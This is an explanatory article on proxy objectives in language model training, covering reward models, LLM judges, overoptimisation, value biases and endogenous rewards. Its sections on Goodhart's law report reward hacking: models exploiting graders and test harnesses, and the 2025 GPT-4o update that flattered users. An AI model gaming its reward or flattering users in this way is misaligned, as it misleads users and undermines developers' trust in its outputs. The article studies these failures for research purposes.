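# Proxy objectives derived from human-generated text and the risk of optimising them

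## Background: language models, rewards and proxies

A proxy objective is a measurable score that people use in place of the true objective, which is what they actually want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and citation counts are a proxy for the worth of research. Developers improve a machine learning system by adjusting it until some number goes up, and that number is usually a proxy. Some of these numbers now come from models trained on human writing. Such a model can predict which of two answers people would prefer, or which experiment they would find dull. Developers use these predictions as scores to train other models, choose tasks for them or rank research ideas. The risk is that a system may raise the score without achieving the true objective.

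Learned scores are appealing because people can recognise many things they cannot define. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers can choose within a minute, but few could write a function that would choose as they would on the next pair. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that the technique emerged "primarily as a method to solve hard-to-specify problems". Researchers do write formulas for some of these qualities, but the formulas often fail to capture what they are meant to measure. Hand-written measures of novelty, for instance, can give random noise the highest score.

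In mathematics and programming, a program can check some answers by comparing them with a known answer or running a set of tests. In other fields a person has to judge the answer, which is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, a post from the GPT-3 period, gives "How factually accurate is this claim?" as an example of a question that people can settle only by checking things carefully. A model that predicts the human verdict costs far less per answer, so developers can apply it millions of times.

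### Next-token prediction and base models

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To train one, developers feed it human writing and adjust its parameters so that the token the writer actually used becomes more probable. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, write the objective as

maximise the sum of log π(a | s),

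where s is the text so far, a is the token that came next, π is the model and the sum runs over every position in the training text. Suppose a film review contains the words "so dull that I left", and the model gives "left" a probability of 20% after "so dull that I". That position contributes ln 0.2, or about −1.61. If training raises the probability to 40%, the contribution improves to about −0.92. Over a very large body of text, the model can keep improving only by picking up whatever regularities help with prediction. These include grammar and facts, and also the ways people write when they admire something or are bored by it. Nothing in the objective marks a passage as true or good. A common opinion earns a high probability because it is common.

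A base model is a language model that has had only this training. It continues text and does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009, much as a scraped web page might. The web edition of the same textbook, the RLHF Book, prints this output beside the reply of Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training. That reply names Bush and gives the dates of both his terms in two sentences.

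This further training is called post-training. It usually starts with more next-token prediction, on well-written examples of questions and answers. Developers then optimise the model against a score, so they need a way to produce that score.

### Reward models, judges and rubrics

A reward model is a model that gives an output a numerical score after training on comparisons or other records of human choice. In the standard recipe, people see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number, and fit that number to the choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

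P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly. When raters pick A nine times in ten, the gap settles near 2.2, because sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.9.

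Only the gap between the two scores affects the prediction. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. The gap reflects how reliably raters choose A, not how much better A is. If 99 raters in 100 prefer A, the fitted gap is about 4.6, whether they find A slightly better or far better. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to restore the missing information by adding a term for the strength of each preference. Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling* that the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

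Collecting human comparisons costs money, so many developers now use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to judge two answers impartially, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and not to favour the longer answer or the one that comes first. The model then writes a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. The judge needs no training on new human comparisons. Its interpretation of "depth" or "creativity" comes from its earlier training, including the human writing it learned from as a base model. According to Lambert, LLM judges tend to do worse on reward model benchmarks than models trained for the purpose.

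A rubric is a written list of criteria that an LLM judge uses to grade an output, which narrows the judge's discretion. For a question about a painkiller, the list might contain "states the maximum daily dose", "warns about alcohol" and "avoids unexplained jargon", with points for each. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. The author of a rubric can see and edit what earns points, which is hard to do with the parameters of a reward model. But the list covers only what its author thought to write down, and the judge still has to decide what counts as unexplained jargon. Using a rubric therefore brings back part of the original problem of specification, divided among the individual criteria.

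### Optimising against a score

The policy is the model that researchers train or select to score well. The simplest way to get higher scores from it is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. If one answer in ten has a feature that greatly raises the proxy score, best-of-16 returns an answer with that feature about 81% of the time. The method is crude but can work well. With WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to answer questions, OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat the model it had trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

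Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model or judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Because these changes accumulate, reinforcement learning may end up producing outputs that the original model would almost never have generated, whereas best-of-n can return only something that the original model produced within n attempts.

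To describe how far a policy has moved, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). It compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. For each output, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's probability, then average these values, weighting each output by how often the policy produces it. Imagine a model that can only answer "yes" or "no". It starts at 50% for each, and training moves it to 90% "yes". The divergence is

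0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and is zero when a policy is identical to its starting model. If the starting model outputs "yes" only 1% of the time, a policy that outputs it 90% of the time has a divergence of about 3.8 nats. The same policy would have a smaller divergence from a starting model that already output "yes" often, because making a rare output common increases divergence the most.

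For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from n alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 draws per prompt. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimisation and uses reinforcement learning for more.

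Many training recipes also include the divergence in the objective. Li and colleagues present a version that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is a constant set by the developer. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, and they point out that a policy can drift in ways that don't affect any score.

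### Goodhart's law, overoptimisation and reward hacking

The concern that optimising a proxy can make it unreliable is older than language models. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, raised it in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in a volume from a conference held in Sydney in July 1975, and lists it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and argued that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply moves with inflation, and try to control inflation by restricting that measure. The relationship can then break down because financial institutions invent new kinds of asset, an explanation that McIntyre (2000) quotes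 from a reference work.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audit in British universities. Following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship). She was discussing examination results. Once everyone expects a good degree, an employer learns less about a person from their degree.

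The banks Goodhart wrote about knew about the target and reacted to it. A proxy can also fail when nothing reacts to it, as in a best-of-n procedure, because choosing the highest-scoring output also favours outputs whose scores are mistakenly high. Machine-learning researchers therefore use Goodhart's law more broadly than Goodhart did, and they have more specific terms for these failures.

Overoptimisation is the regime in which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. Typically the two improve together before the true objective starts to decline. Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that an overoptimised policy really has become better at earning the proxy score, including on prompts it has never seen. The fault is in the proxy,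 which no longer tracks the true objective. Detecting the decline requires a second measurement that the policy was not trained on. In experiments this is often a gold reward, a stronger or more trusted score that stands in for the true objective.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy score without serving the true objective, or at its expense. Overoptimisation, by contrast, describes how the proxy and true scores move as optimisation increases. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's score. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert describes more recent training on programming and other multi-step tasks, where models exploit the grader or the test harness (the software that runs the tests) instead of solving the problem. A policy may find such a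 trick early, while its work on other prompts is still improving. Conversely, performance on the true objective may decline through many small changes of style that nobody would individually call hacks.

An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 shows why reward hacking and overoptimisation need separate evidence. The company had updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was alarmingly flattering. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was incredibly powerful. According to Lambert, offline benchmarks had looked good and users in A/B tests had preferred the update, although expert testers said that it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew it within days. The flattery fits the definition of reward hacking, even though the model broke no rule and tampered with no test. Lambert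 also treats the episode as overoptimisation, which is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring sycophancy at several points in the training run, and OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in place before release.

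## How human value judgements enter a language model

A base model learns to predict text, and much of that text contains people's judgements. Reviewers rate restaurants, forum users tell a stranger that he treated his sister badly, and referees explain why a paper adds nothing new. Predicting the next word of such a passage well requires predicting the judgement it expresses. For example, after "The soup was cold, the waiter was rude, and we will", the word "never" is more likely than "definitely".

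The verdict also depends on who is writing. Suppose that 80% of the comments about steakhouses in the training text come from people who enjoy meat, and that they praise the food 90% of the time. The other 20% come from vegetarians, who praise it 10% of the time. When nothing in a comment identifies the writer, the best prediction for praise is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the comment opens with "As a vegetarian", the best prediction drops to 0.1. In general,

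P(verdict | text) = sum over kinds of writer k of P(k | text) × P(verdict | k, text).

A model can approximate this sum without storing a list of writers, but it would predict less accurately if it didn't use the clues about the writer. Training therefore pushes it towards modelling many evaluators rather than one set of values. The 74% reflects the mix of writers rather than any one person's opinion, so it would fall to 50% if vegetarians wrote half of the comments, even if nobody changed their mind.

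### Whose text, and whose values

How much each person's value judgements count in a language model depends on which texts its developers collect. Google trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) gives these figures and warns that BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of this century. People who write little, or whose writing never reaches the web, have little weight, and so do opinions that people seldom write down.

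*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reviews earlier work which found that language models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. But in one study the paper cites, OpenAI models that typically gave liberal answers gave notably conservative ones about religion. This is easier to explain if different groups dominate the text on different topics than if the model has a single political outlook.

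If a model contains many evaluators, a prompt should be able to call up a particular one. Khan and colleagues tested this with five large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They prompted each model to answer 180 survey questions as a person from each of 15 countries would, and compared the results with real survey data. The average distance between a model's answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt with optimised instructions and worked examples cut the ratio to 1.94. Even with that prompt, a country's real answers were closer on average to another country's answers than to the model's imitation.

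Part of this gap may be an artefact, because national figures summarise many people, and summaries differ less than individual answers do. All five models had also been post-trained to give answers that annotators like, which may make it harder for them to imitate anyone else. Still, the result limits how far the idea of many evaluators can be taken, because a model may have learned from writers in Jordan and Nigeria without being able to reproduce what Jordanians or Nigerians think.

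### The moral direction

Schramowski and colleagues looked for moral judgements inside BERT, a language model that learned from ordinary human writing by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next one. BERT can convert a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the sentence as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers wanted to know whether a single line through this space runs from things people should not do to things they should.

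They began with 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" through neutral words such as "dream" to "smile". They put each verb into ten question templates, including "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the resulting embeddings. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. This became the moral direction, m. The moral score of any new phrase is

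score = u · m,

where u is the phrase's embedding and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Finally, they rescaled the scores so that "kill people", the most extreme phrase, received −1.

The procedure uses no labels marking verbs as good or bad, but its result depends heavily on which verbs are chosen. The moral direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among the verbs Schramowski and colleagues chose. With randomly chosen verbs, the top direction accounted for about 15% on average, and its scores correlated at best moderately with human judgements. So BERT's embeddings contained the moral information, but the researchers found it by supplying verbs that differed mainly in how acceptable they are.

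To test the scores, the team asked 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 crowd workers in ten countries yes-or-no questions such as "Should I steal money?" BERT's scores correlated with the human answers at 0.78 for the first group and 0.79 for the second. The direction also handled some contexts that reverse a verb's meaning, as the first two rows below show. In the human columns, 1 means everyone answered yes and −1 means everyone answered no.

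| Phrase | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

BERT's errors are large. Its score for helping old people is barely above neutral. The Darmstadt volunteers split evenly on eating meat and about 90% of the crowd workers approved of it, so no single score could have matched both groups, but BERT's is well below either. The correlation can still be near 0.8 because the questions include many obvious cases, and separating murder from greeting a friend is enough to produce much of it. When the researchers had BERT fill in the blank in "Harming strangers is a … behaviour", its top three words were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural".

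The team also used the moral direction as a score to control another model, GPT-2. At each step, a filter removed candidate words that would take the moral score of the text below a threshold. According to an automated toxicity detector, 9.8% of the test prompts led to at least one highly toxic continuation without the filter, compared with 1.2% when the threshold was zero. A stricter threshold lowered average toxicity further, but it also changed what the text was about. For example, unfiltered models usually completed "99 percent sure it was someone being an" with an insult, whereas one continuation under the strict filter was "angel in my life".

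### ETHICS and Delphi

Around the same time, other researchers were training models directly on moral judgements. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of written scenarios covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Many of the commonsense scenarios come in pairs that differ by a few words, such as firing a gun at a paper target and firing it at a person. Without any training on the dataset, BERT's moral direction identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But Hendrycks and colleagues kept to clear-cut cases and discarded scenarios on which annotators disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model can predict a consensus among those annotators. It is little evidence of how the model handles questions on which people disagree, such as eating meat.

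Delphi, a 2021 project at the Allen Institute for AI, answered a much wider range of questions. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and it returned verdicts such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". When the institute put a demonstration online, users soon found that small additions to a question could reverse the verdict. Delphi could rate even genocide as acceptable if users added that it would make everybody happy.

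Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to Delphi's whole approach. They argued that the average of crowd workers' judgements describes what those workers think, and that presenting it as a moral verdict gives it an authority it lacks. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for describing people's judgements, not a source of advice. The steakhouse problem remains even if Delphi is used only for description, because a single verdict hides both the disagreement and the weights.

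### Utility Engineering and its critics

Later researchers asked whether a model's own choices fit together. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to reply "A" or "B" to indicate which state of the world it would prefer. The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions, which gave them a probability for each choice. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

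P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

Φ converts the gap into a probability, much as the sigmoid does in a reward model. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they could come from a single ranking.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities of different models also became more similar with scale. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train on overlapping data. Their explanation fits the idea that value judgements come from text, but they did not test it by varying the data.

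The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) concerns human lives. For each country, the paper fits a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility a model assigns to saving N people, then calculates how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Because the curve is logarithmic, a model that responds weakly to the number of lives can produce an extreme exchange rate from a slight preference between countries. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 1.15 when a = 0.5.

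Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and 11 countries, using a four-point scale for strength of preference. With no neutral answer available, a hierarchy of countries appeared, as in the original study. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. A lean that disappears when the model can answer "neither" is weak evidence that it values some nationalities ten times as much as others. Forced choices are nevertheless a standard tool in economics, and a consistent lean in them is still a fact about the model.

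Formatting also has large effects. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or had models reply with a number instead of an option's full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

A ranking can also be free of cycles while the quantities behind it conflict. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and had them estimate what the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for one hotel and $380 for another, and both cost $250. The second hotel's price should then have to rise by $80 before the user has no preference between them. When the researchers asked for that increase directly, the models' answers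 often differed greatly from the amounts implied by their first estimates, even after averaging over repeated calls. The models were predicting someone else's preferences, as developers want LLM judges to do. Ford and colleagues did not test judges used in training, but their results give reason to doubt that scores collected with different questions are on the same scale.

Coherent choices may also have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that the choices of seven recent models were coherent, with fitted utilities predicting 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks such as essays and grant abstracts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. In 8,400 paired comparisons, blind LLM judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked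 outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect a difference in effort, because they preferred the work 76.8% of the time when the model had simply been urged to do well. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. The ranking may still be useful to a developer who wants a proxy, as a prediction of what people would judge better.

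### "Love", "Freedom" and the single-token studies

Developers usually build a reward model by fitting a language model to explicit human choices. This should make it less exposed to accidental patterns in the training text, but traces of them may remain. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces in ten open-source reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The highest-scoring token is called optimal and the lowest-scoring pessimal.

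Two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, along with "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The lowest-scoring words were largely violent terms and slurs in the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model. Both models also gave low scores to ordinary names for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama model. The researchers suspect that these names appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference datasets, and that training meant to prevent abuse therefore lowers the scores of the groups who suffer it.

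The reward models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This happened in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". The effect arises partly because positive words are common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, it remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the language model's tendency to give common words a high probability may have carried over into the reward model.

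EloEverything is a website where 12,515 users made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. A typical reward model ordered a random pair of items the same way as the site's human ranking about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The site's users ranked "Universe" first and "Breathing" about 17th out of more than 7,000 items, but the reward models placed both around 320th on average. The users are not a representative sample, and the question they answered, "Which do you rank higher?", is vague. The results still fit a score learned from writing, since people write far more about love than about breathing.

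This study left unclear how much the choice of language model mattered. On its own, that choice predicted which reward models resembled each other, but most of the effect disappeared once the analysis included their positions on a leaderboard. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and again used ten leading reward models. They then compared the ranks of words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. These are agency, which covers individual goals with words such as "success" and "capability", and communion, which covers relationships with words such as "love" and "friends".

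With positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. With negative prompts the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a bias towards certain words. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43. A d of 0.4 means that the averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations, so a random draw from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The contrast is relative, because even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

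A second dictionary, of moral concepts, gave less clear results. With positive prompts, Llama models favoured words for authority and fairness, while Gemma models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families had the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so those three results may reflect a preference for the words themselves more than for the values they name.

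### Tracing the bias back to pretraining

To find the source, Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that the language models Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion in both the post-trained and base versions. The difference therefore existed before either model was trained on human preferences.

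They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the tokens on which the two models differed most. A plain ratio of probabilities is misleading here, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore used

½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave a word 60% and Llama gave it 20%, the result would be about −0.44. A token that rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion would get practically zero. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" came first out of 85,517 tokens. "Love" came second from last, just above a formatting symbol.

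The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" held in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and generally widened as the models grew. This can be true even though Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, because their result averages over many outcomes, while the contrast concerns the probabilities of single words. For example, larger models may agree more closely that peace is better than war but still differ on what comes first in a list of good things.

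To test whether enough preference data can override this inheritance, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 human preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. In tests on subsets of a second dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference.

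That figure applies to one pair of models and one contrast of values. The researchers also tested a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama persisted with the most data they tried. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That group's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases as well. All these tests used very short answers, and none identified which texts made one model favour freedom and the other favour love.

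## Using the probability of text as a reward

The reward models that favour "freedom" or "love" get part of that preference from the language model they are built on and the rest from training on human comparisons. An endogenous reward avoids the cost of collecting comparisons because it is computed from a language model's own token probabilities, with no further training. In its simplest form, it is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an output. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.09 and a reward of ln 0.09, or about −2.41.

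Li and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to argue that probable text should be good text. This method starts from someone's behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. For example, if a driver takes the longer coast road every day, an observer may infer that the driver values the view.

### Deriving the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of actions, one per token. They assume that human writers maximise an unknown reward plus α times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how varied those choices are. Such a writer usually picks good tokens but not always the best one, and a larger α makes the choices more varied.

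Let Q(s, a) be the total reward and entropy bonus that this writer can expect after adding token a to the text s and then continuing optimally. This quantity is the soft Q-function. It determines the writer's probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / sum over all tokens b of exp(Q(s, b) / α).

A language model uses the same formula, called the softmax, to turn the raw number it gives each possible next token (the logit) into a probability. Next-token training adjusts the logits to make human text as probable as possible. One established method of inverse reinforcement learning does the same with Q-values, so Li and colleagues interpret the logits as Q-values.

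The next step is to recover the reward for a single token. Write V(s) for the value of the text so far, defined as α times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, b) / α) over all tokens b. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for a plus the value of the longer text s′, so

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

This subtraction is called the inverse soft Bellman operator. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives Q(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s), and therefore

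r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When these rewards are added up over a response, the −V(s′) from each token cancels the +V(s) from the next. With the value after the last token set to zero, what remains is

total reward = α ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores highest. The derivation ends with the log-probability of the response, the same quantity the simple version started from.

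With α = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into a very simple prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

If people write A six times as often as B, the formula predicts that they will prefer A six times out of seven. Treating frequency as a measure of quality depends entirely on the assumption that human text is near-optimal behaviour. When many people repeat a misconception and few correct it, the misconception gets a higher reward than the correction. The assumption also implies that all writers share a single reward function, although the training text comes from people who disagree. The assumption is easier to defend for a model fine-tuned on carefully selected answers than for one trained on the whole web.

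### The theorems and their tests

Li and colleagues prove two results under this assumption. The first is that the predicted probability that people prefer A to B differs from the true probability by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of a response in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For a response of 100 tokens with α = 1 and ε = 0.02, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A real model's ε is probably much larger than 0.02, because it is a worst case that includes rare tokens.

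The second theorem concerns reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward. A model that imitates human text can compound its errors, because one odd token leads to an unfamiliar context where further errors are more likely. The theorem limits the imitator's shortfall from human performance to a multiple of H²ε, where H is the response length in tokens. After reinforcement learning, the limit is a multiple of Hε. For a 1,000-token response, replacing H² with H reduces that factor from a million to a thousand. These are upper limits, so a lower one doesn't necessarily mean the model has improved. The theorem also describes a policy that maximises the reward with no entropy bonus, and so always gives the most probable response. A second round of reinforcement learning would achieve nothing, because that policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward.

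Li and colleagues describe their experiments as initial. They derived the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba. On RM-Bench, which tests reward models, this endogenous reward picked the better of two answers 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was good gave a score of 64.6%. The endogenous reward did best on safety, at 91.2%, followed by chat, at 84.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and the endogenous reward was right on only 56.7% of mathematics pairs, 53.2% of code pairs and 49.4% of the pairs classed as hard.

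The endogenous reward depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt. It picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with a prompt describing academic preferences, but only 32% of the time with a prompt about literature and art. One would expect this of a model that has learned to predict many different evaluators.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. In the example they give, the original model digressed into writing Python code while the trained model gave a short, clear solution, so some of the gain may have come from staying on task.

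The experiments used a slightly different score from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. In the mathematics training, each token had 0.95 times the weight of the one before it. The 100th token therefore counted for less than 1% as much as the first, so a long solution's final answer barely affected its reward. Unequal weights also stop the V terms from cancelling. This matters because V is partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit at one position changes V there without changing the probabilities.

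*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study, found little information about quality in rewards of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned models for summarisation, translation and mathematics, then compared the extracted rewards with standard quality measures. After ordinary next-token training, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. They rose to between 0.17 and 0.65 when the researchers penalised large token rewards, which pins down V, and mixed some of the model's own outputs into training. They measured these correlations across a whole validation set, where differences in V(prompt) could have hidden a real signal. The first theorem compares responses to the same prompt, so these results do not refute it.

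### The most probable sequence is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which makes it about 11 million times less probable than all heads.

Yet nobody should expect to see 100 heads. Only one sequence is all heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, with a combined probability of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97%. A typical sequence has a log-probability near −67, compared with −51 for all heads. Someone faking a record of the tosses would therefore get the best possible score by writing "heads" 100 times, but anyone who read the record would see that it was fake.

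Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards that forgery. If the policy writes "heads" with probability q, its expected score per toss is

q ln 0.6 + (1 − q) ln 0.4.

The expected reward rises linearly with q, the policy's probability of writing "heads", so the best policy always writes "heads". It scores −0.51 per toss, while a policy that imitates the coin scores −0.67. A KL penalty can limit how far the policy shifts towards heads, but the reward itself still increases with q.

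In text, "heads" corresponds to the most probable next word. Human writers often choose a less probable one because they have a particular name, detail or joke in mind, and much of what a reader learns comes from those words. However, removing variation helps when it is mostly error. For example, most people asked for 7 × 8 write 56, and the other answers are mistakes. This may be why endogenous rewards have done better in mathematics than in open-ended writing.

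### Degenerate text in translation and storytelling

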